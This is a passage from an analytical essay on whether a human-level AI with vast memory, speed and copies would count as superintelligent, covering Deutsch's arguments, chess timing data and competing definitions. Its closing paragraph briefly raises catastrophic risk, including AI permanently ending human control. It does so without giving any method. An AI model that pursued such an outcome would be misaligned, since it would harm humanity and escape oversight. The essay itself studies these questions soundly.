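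Testing fifty problems with six combinations of equipment would take 300 runs. These would cost $60,000 at $200 a run, the price of one of OpenAI's August solutions, or $30 million at the price of the HAWK attack. Human specialists could also try the problems, with the same search engine, notes and proof checker and several months for each problem. Their reasoning is at human level by definition, so any improvement would directly measure the value of the tools, though nobody can give them a model's memory or speed.

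## Whether speed and memory can replace deeper insight

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks technology could speed up human brains and add to their memory, though nobody can do either yet. From this he argues that no AI will ever understand something that people in principle cannot. If he is right, a top expert, the assembled system and any quality superintelligence all have the same *theoretical ceiling*, the limit on what a mind could understand or solve given unlimited time and memory.

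### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out the argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel:

1. A brain is a general-purpose computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that another computer can run.
2. Any limit that comes from the brain's hardware is therefore a limit of speed or memory.
3. People can overcome both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
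4. Specialised brain tissue, for love or mathematical insight perhaps, makes no difference. It affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it.
5. That leaves the software. People already have a program that can create explanations, so an AI with human-level general intelligence could reach the same explanations as people, and no others.

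The astronomer Martin Rees thinks aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that even an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. An ape's brain has less memory, but people don't use all of theirs at once. For example, Deutsch wasn't using his ability to play the piano while he talked to Patel.

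The first four steps concern hardware and are fairly strong, but the fifth is weaker. A phone can run any chess program that fits in its memory, but it can't play chess until someone installs one. A brain might likewise be able to run a program for understanding some very deep theory without its owner ever finding that program. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks their ability to guess and criticise explanations has no built-in limit. Nobody has proved a result about explanations similar to Turing's proof that one machine can run every program.

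Patel doubts that anyone can expand the speed and memory of human brains easily or without limit. This objection matters less for the AI system, because engineers can already run software on faster machines and give it more storage.

### A complete list of ways to think

Another argument for the same conclusion is based on an attempt to list every possible way of reasoning. It defines intelligence as making sense of things under constraints, such as missing information, scarce resources or conflicting goals. A mind can respond by reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring or reorganising what it has. The argument derives exactly eight modes of reasoning from these responses and the kinds of constraint they deal with. On this view, a mind that used all eight perfectly would have nothing left to discover about how to think, so more speed and memory would make it super-equipped but not superintelligent.

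Even if the list is complete, we can infer little from it about how well a mind can think. Engineers can build any digital circuit from one kind of part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Yet a pocket calculator and a chess computer made from these gates have very different abilities because the gates are connected differently. Similarly, a novice and a grandmaster choose from the same legal chess moves, but the grandmaster chooses better ones.

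The categories are so broad that almost any discovery would fit one of them. Einstein's theory of gravity, for instance, counts as a reinterpretation of space and time, but knowing that "reinterpret" was an option would not have helped anyone find the theory.

The argument also leaves room for minds to improve until they use all eight modes perfectly, and it gives no reason to think that top experts are close to that point. A system that was better than any expert at choosing when to reinterpret a problem and when to restructure it would reason better at each step. Most people would call that deeper insight, which the thought experiment excludes.

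People can check a result without understanding it. A program can confirm that an attack on a cipher recovers the secret key, whether or not anyone knows why the attack works. Lean has confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can yet explain in full, so people can already rely on the theorem. A further claim is that a result would not be intelligent at all if nobody could ever explain it to a person. The Riemann proof doesn't refute that claim, because people may eventually understand the proof.

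### Thoughts too large for one mind

Deutsch's argument assumes that people can add memory whenever they need it. But a person can write down only the ideas they have already had, even with an unlimited notebook, and coming up with some ideas may require holding more facts in mind at once than anyone can.

Cowan estimates that human working memory holds three to five chunks. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), cites a similar limit from the psychologist Gary Klein. According to Klein, people imagining how a situation will develop usually handle only about three causes and six steps.

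Suppose a field has 100 relevant findings, and someone can discover a new idea only by considering the right six together. There are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. A mind that could hold six findings at once and examined one set per second would need up to 38 years to find the idea, while a mind 1,000 times faster would need up to two weeks. If the idea depended on ten findings, and both minds could hold ten at once, the slower one would need up to 550,000 years and the faster one up to 550. A mind that could hold only four findings would never see either idea as a whole, however fast it was.

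People often get round this limit by dividing a large thought into smaller ones. Anyone who has learned calculus can treat a derivative as a single item, although Newton and Leibniz took years to work it out. This method works when the smaller ideas are useful or at least look promising on their own, but not when each seems worthless until all the others are in place. Nobody knows how many important ideas are like that, since people would not have noticed the ones they missed.

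Adding working memory to a mind may also be harder than adding storage to a computer. Sotala points out that installing more memory chips in a computer that simulates a human brain would not enlarge the simulated person's working memory. Some psychologists think that people with a good working memory are mainly better at separating relevant information from irrelevant. If they are right, expanding working memory would mostly mean improving a skill, and the thought experiment holds the reasoner's skills fixed.

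### How long "in principle" can take

A person could in principle run Llama 3 70B with pencil and paper. Each token takes about 140 billion multiplications and additions, so a person doing one per second without sleep would need more than 4,400 years to produce the first token. If the model was writing in Hungarian, a person who understood no Hungarian would still produce correct Hungarian.

Deutsch could answer that following a program's instructions is different from making the program part of your own mind, and that only the second leads to understanding. But someone whose brain had thousands of times its original speed and memory might have little in common with the person they used to be. It would then be odd to describe what they understood as something people can understand.

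Patel raised the same difficulty by citing a national literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level and can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thought that, apart from people with brain damage, they could learn to understand it, because what they lack is knowledge and interest. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

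Deutsch accepts that practical limits exist. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. His claim is only about what people could understand with enough time and equipment. If people needed 10,000 years to design a new antibiotic, that ability would not help someone who needs the drug this year.

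### Vinge's dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that speed could replace deeper insight. He asked whether a dog's mind running extremely fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Vinge thought a sped-up human mind would be superhuman only in a weak sense, and that the strong sense involved more than speed.

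Deutsch would probably reply that a dog is not a universal explainer, so we can't learn anything about faster people from a faster dog. When Patel asked him about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, Deutsch answered that instinct can deal with situations an animal has never met. A wolf chasing a rabbit avoids trees it has never seen, because its genes contain a sophisticated program for doing so. Another wolf would do the same. But neither could tell a story about the chase, and Deutsch considers storytelling the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. If a dog's mind is also a program of this kind, running it faster only produces the same behaviour sooner.

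This reply assumes that minds have only one such threshold to cross, and that people have crossed it. Computers offer some support, because a machine that can run any program can run every program that a better machine can. But if minds had a second threshold, people would be in the dog's position, unaware of what they were missing.

It is also unclear whether today's AI systems have crossed the threshold that Deutsch describes. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks human thought is mainly about choosing what to pursue. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem, and Deutsch said that would convince him. On his view, speeding up a system that could not choose and explain in this way would be more like speeding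 up a dog's mind.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry called the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis from team member Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be unable to form truly new ones. The team imagines a model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science that existed before Newton, so without calculus or the law of gravitation. The team thinks it highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity.

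Few people from that period could have done so either. Einstein built on generations of work by mathematicians and physicists, and on many measurements. A fairer test would give the model the same instruments and let it accumulate its own results for as long as human scientists had. A human-level reasoner should pass, since by definition it can do whatever a Newton or an Einstein could at each step. If today's models would fail, they do not yet reason at a human level in this respect, and faster chips would not change that.

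The philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity help show where memory and speed are most useful. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within existing rules, such as an unexpected move in Go. *Transformative* creativity changes the rules or concepts themselves, as quantum theory did. A large memory clearly helps with combination, and speed helps with exploration. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's achievements so far arguably belong mostly to these two kinds. Neither memory nor speed obviously produces new concepts, although trying many combinations may reveal that the old ones don't work.

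### What a million-fold speed-up can reach

How much speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. The table shows the effect of making a computer a million times faster. The sizes in the "before" column are examples:

| Amount of work for a problem of size *n* | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| *n*² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
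| *n*³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 70 |

If each extra step in a search doubles the work, a million-fold speed-up extends the search by only 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the work grows with the square of the size of the problem, the same speed-up allows problems 1,000 times as large. The work of comparing every pair of findings to look for links like Swanson's grows in this second way.

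Deutsch's travelling salesman example shows what a better method can do. The obvious way to find the shortest route is to measure every route. With 16 cities and a fixed starting city, there are about 1.3 trillion routes. If a computer could just manage 16 cities this way, one a million times faster could manage only 20.

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a way to avoid most of this work. Suppose a salesman has visited Paris and Rome and is now in Vienna. The order of the earlier stops doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so the computer can keep the shortest route to this point and discard the others. For *n* cities, the number of steps is roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ, which grows much more slowly than the number of routes.

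| | Original speed | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring every route | 16 cities | 20 cities |
| Held and Karp's method | 30 cities | 48 cities |

The new method at the original speed handles ten more cities than the old method at a million times that speed. It has to store about 32 billion results for 30 cities, but memory alone would not have been enough, because someone had to see which results were worth storing.

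Both methods guarantee the shortest route for any arrangement of cities. Later methods exploit patterns in particular arrangements and usually do far better. In 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points on a circuit board and proved that it was the shortest. A problem that looks hopeless in the table may therefore be manageable in practice if someone finds the right approach.

These examples show that insight can help more than an enormous increase in speed. But Held and Karp were people, and a fast human-level reasoner could look for methods like theirs instead of measuring more routes. A million-fold speed-up could save centuries in that search if the reasoner can recognise promising ideas along the way. If each step towards a new method doubles the number of ideas to consider, though, the same speed-up allows only about 20 more steps.

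### What extra thinking time adds in chess

Chess is a good way to measure how far thinking time can replace skill, because players have ratings and games are timed. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score 64% of the points, according to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

On the chess site Lichess, players in some tournaments can choose to halve their own time before a game. *Fair time handicaps* estimated how many Elo points of playing strength a player loses by doing this, using tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player had halved their time. All the players were rated between 1500 and 2300.

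*Elo points gain from doubling time*, a forum discussion with Muller and Kaufman, gives figures for the chess program Komodo. Kai Laskos ran Komodo 5 at different speeds against a fixed opponent. For several Komodo versions, Larry Kaufman compared two editions that were identical except that one ran almost exactly twice as fast.

| Player | Increase in time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 seconds to 1 minute per game | 293 |
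| People | 1.5 to 3 minutes per game | 168 |
| People | 2.5 to 5 minutes per game | 155 |
| Komodo 5 | 0.5 to 1 second per move | 107 |
| Komodo 5 | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 93 |
| Komodo 5 | 2 to 4 seconds per move | 81 |
| Komodo, average of several versions | About 15 to 30 seconds per move | About 70 |

People gained more from each doubling than Komodo did, but much of the first figure probably reflects how fast they could move the pieces. The gains also shrank as the time increased. Each doubling in Laskos's tests was worth about 13% less than the one before. If that continued, all the doublings from half a second onwards would together be worth

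107 + 93 + 81 + … ≈ 107 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 820 points.

The first three doublings would already have provided a third of this gain. Laskos estimated that at tournament speed, about three minutes per move, another doubling would add only 40 points. Part of the decline in gains may come from chess itself, since strong programs draw many of their games and even a perfect player could not win them all.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studied how often chess players blundered with different amounts of time left. A small increase in the difficulty of the position affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in time. Extra time also reduced blunders proportionally more among stronger players. This suggests that extra time helps partly by letting players use knowledge they already have, so a beginner with an hour to think may still not know what to look for.

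The same study found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because they stopped to think when they were in trouble. Simply comparing quick and slow moves would therefore make thinking longer look harmful.

### Search and judgement in a chess engine

An experiment with a chess engine separates speed from judgement more cleanly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a neural network that suggests good moves from the position on the board. Without looking ahead, it had a rating of 1,658. With the same weights and 100,000 searches per move to look ahead, its rating rose to 3,251. Those searches took less than five seconds per move on an ordinary graphics card.

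This is strong evidence that speed can make up for limited judgement. A gain of 1,593 points means the fast version would almost never lose to the one that played on first impressions. But the first 10,000 searches added 1,456 of those points, and the remaining 90,000 added only 137.

The experiment also shows the value of better judgement. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the original, reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches, while the original reached about 3,114 with only 10,000. Even with ten times as many searches, the smaller network was 241 points behind. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches had added 176 points to its score. Even if each further tenfold increase added as much, it would need about 230 times as many searches as the original to catch up. Each search takes less computation with a smaller network, so the difference in total computation would be smaller.

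*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. The team that built Deep Blue had expected 200 points per tenfold increase. Programmers also improved their methods during those decades, so some of the measured gain came from their insight rather than from faster hardware.

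A larger brain may help more than a faster one. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* says that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 rating points, and very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. The second figure is little more than a guess, because it relies on a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence among people and extends it far beyond the range of real human brains.

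Chess probably makes speed look more useful than it is in other fields. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out what each move will do without making it. A company director or a biologist has no perfect model of the world, so they can't look 100,000 moves ahead in the same way.

### Expertise as stored patterns

How experts think also makes it harder to distinguish memory from insight. Sotala draws on psychologists who explain expertise as a large collection of *mental representations*, patterns an expert uses to judge what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next. An expert usually recognises the situation and knows what to do, whereas a novice compares the options one by one.

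Klein's best-known example is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect. The room was too hot for such a small fire and too quiet for so much heat. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein thinks the lieutenant felt something was wrong because the scene did not match the kitchen fires in his memory.

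If insight is mostly pattern recognition, a system that knows more patterns would have more insight. Sotala thinks this applies even to mathematics, where solving problems depends heavily on knowing many methods and recognising when a familiar result might help. An assembled system with a top expert's patterns in every field would recognise things no single person could, even if it was never better than the best specialist in any one field.

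A system with encyclopaedic memory would not necessarily have these patterns. The lieutenant could not at first say what had alarmed him, so he could hardly have written it in a manual. Experts build these patterns through practice and feedback. Sotala cites a survey which found that weather forecasters and chess masters, who soon learn whether they were right, performed well, while stockbrokers and parole officers, who get less useful feedback or work with less predictable events, performed poorly. A system could remember every parole decision and still predict badly if the records contained few reliable clues.

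Extra time should help more when a situation is unfamiliar, because experts then have to imagine how it might develop. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects.

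The forecaster Bill Flack had to predict whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first checked whether scientists could still detect it after so many years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian enemies and contamination after death, and considered what each would require. This was slow work, but no single step needed exceptional intelligence. A fast human-level reasoner could do the same for thousands of questions, consider many more possible causes and revisit each forecast whenever the news changed.

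Greater memory and speed alone would give an AI a large advantage, but they would not make everything predictable. Sotala quotes Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who argue that long-term political forecasts fail because history is too complex to predict. Knowing more patterns and having more time to think can help only where there are regularities to find.

### Universal AI and the room above human level

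*Universal AI* is a mathematical theory of the most intelligent system possible. It measures a system's intelligence by its performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and *V* is the system's expected reward on that task. A task with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

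An imaginary system called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable theory of how its world works and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it adjusts the weights and chooses the action with the best expected long-term result. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many theories and no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. Programmers can build approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that crude approximations need vastly more computing power for each small improvement.

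The theory sets an upper limit on intelligence but does not suggest a barrier at the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that the advantages of digital minds keep growing with computing power. They conclude that machine intelligence is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones.

The theory supports the claim that intelligence can exceed human level more strongly than it supports any particular way of getting there. Genewein and colleagues also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for our world. They warn that giving today's models more time to think soon stops helping, and that better individual systems will probably require new methods as well as more computing power.

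Deutsch could accept all of this. His ceiling is on what a mind can eventually explain, while AIXI's score also depends on how much a mind achieves with the evidence it has so far. AIXI makes fewer wrong predictions on average than any other system while it learns. Suppose two scientists will both discover the same law, but one needs 10 experiments and the other needs 100. If each experiment takes a month, the first will finish in ten months and the second in more than eight years. They have the same ceiling, and thinking faster would not shorten the experiments.

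People could therefore have the same theoretical limit as an AI and still be unable to compete with it. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. They find it hard to argue that such a collection would not be superintelligent, even though no single system would be a greater genius than a human.

In chess, a few extra minutes can give a player a large advantage over an equally good opponent. *Fair time handicaps* estimates that a player who gets about a quarter of the usual time in a four-minute game, with two seconds added per move, plays about 343 rating points below normal strength. That player would score about 12% against an equally good opponent with the full time.

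## Tests for calling the system superintelligent

An AI that understands no more than the best people but easily outworks them counts as superintelligent under some definitions but not others. Published definitions differ on how large its advantage must be, on which tasks, and over whom.

### How much is "greatly"?

Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, a superintelligence must greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* required an intellect to be "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

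The assembled system fits the later wording better. It would far outperform people at work that depends on recall, calculation or long hours, which covers much of science, law and engineering. It is harder to call the system much smarter than the best brains, as the earlier wording requires, because at each step it is only as smart as they are. Social skills are a doubtful case under either wording. A system 50 times faster than a person can do 50 minutes of human thinking in each minute of a negotiation, but nobody knows whether that would make it much better than the best human negotiator.

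The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, requires a superintelligence's lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. It also includes a less demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The assembled system meets that milestone by assumption.

Suppose a chess champion is rated 2,850 and the median professional 2,500. The gap is 350 points, so superintelligence would start at twice that gap above the champion, or 2,850 + 700 = 3,550. Thinking 50 times faster gives the champion 5.6 doublings of thinking time, and each doubling would have to add about 124 points to reach that rating. In the tests of extra thinking time, a doubling gave people at least 155 points but gave the program Komodo only about 70 at longer time limits. Speed alone would therefore probably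 not raise the champion to 3,550. With a modern chess program as a tool, the system would pass easily, though most of its playing strength would come from the program.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, uses that term for the point at which AI modestly exceeds human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks. The assembled system would fit that description well.

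"Virtually all domains" is as vague as "greatly". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Someone who claims to have built AGI can widen or narrow the list of tasks afterwards. The paper also gives the best reply, which is that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, any further requirement seems metaphysical rather than practical.

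### The Levels of AGI scale

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults.

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
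| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Levels of AGI" defines superintelligence as a general system at Level 5, meaning one that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs at Level 5 but isn't a superintelligence because it does only one thing. The gap between Levels 4 and 5 is larger than it looks, because Level 4 only requires a system to match the top 1% of skilled adults. In a profession with a million members, 10,000 people are in the top 1%, so a system could reach Level 4 while thousands of people still outperform it.

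Without its memory, tools and speed, the human-level reasoner would match the best person in each field, which puts it at Level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale. With them, it reaches Level 5 if it outperforms those people by any margin, and how it does so doesn't matter. This makes Level 5 one of the easiest definitions of superintelligence for the assembled system to meet.

On some tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, extra time and memory hardly help, so the system might only match human performance. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks a system has to pass, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%.

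Checking that a system outperforms every human is difficult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing their results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. The assembled system would show exceptional memory and speed, with reasoning at the top of the human range.

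If one adult in 100,000 is a top expert in some field, a sample of 1,000 adults has only about a 1% chance of including one. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a 99th-percentile score on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

### Ngo's time-limited experts

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI can justify an opinion or look up a fact as well as the experts can. A one-hour AGI can diagnose patients and sit exams, and a one-month AGI can found a company or become proficient in a new field. A one-year AGI can do nearly everything. Ngo argues that people can almost always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

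Only the people have a time limit, so a slow human-level reasoner could pass by working longer. If the limit applied to both sides, speed would matter a great deal, because a system 50 times faster than a person could do more than a 40-hour week's work in an hour.

A commenter objected that the time limit ignores years of preparation. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions that took years to build. The commenter had spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a laser sensor, and could then respond to design suggestions at once. Ngo replied that the fair test would be the month of research, not the quick answers that followed.

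The assembled system's memory contains what experts have published but not their unwritten intuitions, so it would have to build its own. At 50 times human speed, it could work through a month of working hours in about three and a half hours, but this would help it build intuitions only if it could retain what it learned, which current AI systems do poorly.

### DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a research field or a large corporation, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. By their standard, a system is superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms such groups on virtually all tasks in a tenth of the time or less.

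They also say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and this bar. The assembled system meets that lower standard even without counting its speed. Whether it can reach the full bar depends partly on how many copies its owner can run.

Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 expert-years of work, which the system has to match in one year. A year has 8,760 hours and a person works about 2,000 of them, so a copy that never stops has 4.4 times the working hours. If it also thinks 50 times faster, it does

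50 × 4.38 ≈ 219 expert-years of work per year,

and the job takes 100,000 ÷ 219 ≈ 460 copies.

That assumes that no copy ever waits for anything. Under Amdahl's law, waiting reduces each copy's output considerably:

| Share of an expert's time spent thinking | Expert-years per copy per year | Copies needed | Time for a ten-year sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 219 | About 460 | 17 days |
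| 88% | 32 | About 3,100 | 4 months |
| 50% | 8.6 | About 12,000 | 14 months |
| 10% | 4.9 | About 21,000 | 2 years |

At standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to spend 88% of its time on professional tasks producing tokens. The corresponding share for a human expert is unknown and surely varies by field.

Existing hardware could probably run this many copies, unless the model is very large. By Erdil's figures, 3,100 copies at top speed would take up hardware that could run about 1.4 million slower ones, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the newest Nvidia chips works out to 10 million.

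The last column of the table shows a harder limit, because extra copies don't help when each step depends on the one before. If half the work consists of waiting, a ten-year sequence takes 14 months, which misses the one-year deadline however many copies the owner runs.

The table also assumes that the waits fall within an expert's working hours, as when a programmer waits for tests. Waits for cells or patients already continue overnight and at weekends, so working around the clock does not shorten them, and no amount of intelligence could remove them. The time limit therefore makes sense only for tasks without such long waits. Genewein and colleagues offer the factor of ten only as a rough figure.

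AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* also judges speed by finished work in its definition of a "superhuman coder". A company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. An agent that thinks 50 times faster can do that only if thinking takes up at least 98.6% of the engineer's time on a task.

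Ngo's own standard for superintelligence is usually a system that beats all 8 billion people working together for a year. If every person counted as an expert, that would take about 37 million copies, each doing 219 expert-years of work. But most people know nothing about a given problem, so they would be much weaker competition than 8 billion experts.

### Why expert-years cannot simply be added up

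The amount of work done in an expert-year depends on the expert, but the calculation treats it as fixed. *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains how differences in skill multiply. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, so the differences multiply further, and one talented person can sometimes outperform a mediocre team.

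The essay illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The problem is to find how far the fly travels. Someone could calculate each leg of its journey and add up an infinite series, or might notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. Dividing the legs among ten people would be a poor substitute for noticing this.

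On harder problems, a weaker team may never finish. Other physicists' years of work could not simply replace Einstein's, for example. The essay reports a feeling among physicists that general relativity might have arrived much later without his intuitive leap, because the observations of the time did not require the theory.

Genewein and colleagues let people choose the best possible team from the whole human population, even if that team is a single outstanding person. The assembled system is assumed to match that person's reasoning, but it does not follow that hundreds of copies would be hundreds of times as useful. According to the essay, a million Einsteins probably would not all have a genius's impact on one project, since many would end up doing routine work or waiting for experiments.

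Diminishing returns affect the human team as well, and it relies more on numbers. Suppose that a group's output grows only with the square root of its size, so that 10,000 experts achieve 100 times as much as one. In ten years they produce the equivalent of 1,000 expert-years. With *n* copies, the system needs

219 × √*n* = 1,000, so *n* ≈ 21.

That is far fewer than 460. If thinking is 88% of the work, the number falls from about 3,100 to 990. The faster each worker is, the less a team loses by having too many members. In practice both sides would have coordination costs, and Genewein and colleagues generously assume that the people coordinate well.

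The formula leaves out the human team's diversity. Its members come from different places and have different training, whereas copies of one model share the same blind spots. They may all miss a solution that lies in one of those blind spots, whether there are 21 copies or 3,100.

### The choice of opponent

OpenAI's Sam Altman has described superintelligence in at least three ways, each comparing AI with a different human standard. In September 2025 he said that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it made scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 he said that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive could, including himself (Angelo, 2026). Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes a stricter version from a podcast, in which the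 AI must be a better US president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory than any person can be, "even with the assistance of AI".

The system's lead over an expert depends on whether the expert can use software. In a hypothetical example, a job takes an expert 100 hours unaided, or 40 hours with a search engine and other software. One copy of the system uses the same software and works 50 times faster, with no waiting, so it takes 48 minutes. That is 125 times faster than the unaided expert, but 50 times faster than the expert with software.

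| Opponent | Opponent's time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One expert without tools | 100 hours | The system is 125 times faster |
| One expert with the same tools | 40 hours | The system is 50 times faster |
| 100 experts with tools, if the job splits perfectly | 24 minutes | The experts are twice as fast |
| 100 experts with tools, if it can't be split | 40 hours | The system is 50 times faster |

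A second copy would be enough for a tie in the third row. If only the quality of the result mattered, not the time taken, the expert with tools might also match the system, except where the system recalled something the expert would never have thought to look up.

Organisations are better opponents when they have time to prepare. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop that may have spent months deciding where to post its staff, but when someone steals chewing gum, the employee at the door reacts no faster than anyone else would. The assembled system could make the same preparations and also think 50 times faster during the theft.

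*Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses the most demanding human comparison, defining superintelligence by intellectual feats that no collection of humans can perform. The essay's "bare baseline" is many systems with enormous memory that run at 100 times human speed, each much more capable than the top human expert. The assembled system matches much of this description, but it isn't much more capable than the top expert. It could do things that no group of people could do by a given deadline. With unlimited time, though, people might repeat everything it did, especially if Deutsch is right that they can in principle understand whatever an AI can.

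### The moving human standard

Comparing an AI with people also means comparing it with their tools, which keep improving. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a "moving target" because education, textbooks and new technology all raise it. At the extreme, people could match any AI by building a superintelligence to do the task, and then no system could count as superhuman. The researchers therefore give their experts only the technology of 2010, which would not let them build a superintelligence within ten years.

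Comparing the system with human experts from a fixed date, such as 2010, creates problems. A present-day biology laboratory can edit genes with CRISPR, which no laboratory could do in 2010, so it might outperform the whole field of 2010 biologists at some tasks without being superintelligent. The system could also answer a question that scientists resolved in 2015 just by recalling their answer, so a fair test would need problems that are still unsolved.

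The alternative is to let people use whatever tools they would normally use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human opponents should have tools, including AI, but they lean towards realistic comparisons. For example, one might judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance software. This fits Krakauer's view that intelligence belongs to people together with their tools. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI, but warn that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests memory if everyone can search the internet.

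If the tools include the AI being tested, the test is whether people can add anything to it. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it, because it may set a much higher bar and because the name wrongly suggests that people would have no role. People would still be needed to get results that they find worthwhile.

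How much people could add to the assembled system depends on whether they supply more work or different ideas. If a million copies spent 88% of their time thinking, they would do about 32 million expert-years of work a year, and 10,000 human experts would add only 0.03%. But if all the copies share a blind spot, one person without it could solve a problem that the copies never would.

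## What it would mean for catastrophic risk

AI copies that share a blind spot could still do enormous damage. The disasters that worry AI safety researchers most would kill millions of people or permanently end human control of the world. Some routes to such a disaster may require a mind better than any human's, but others require only work that skilled people can already do. Those routes become more dangerous when an AI does the work faster and in far greater quantity.

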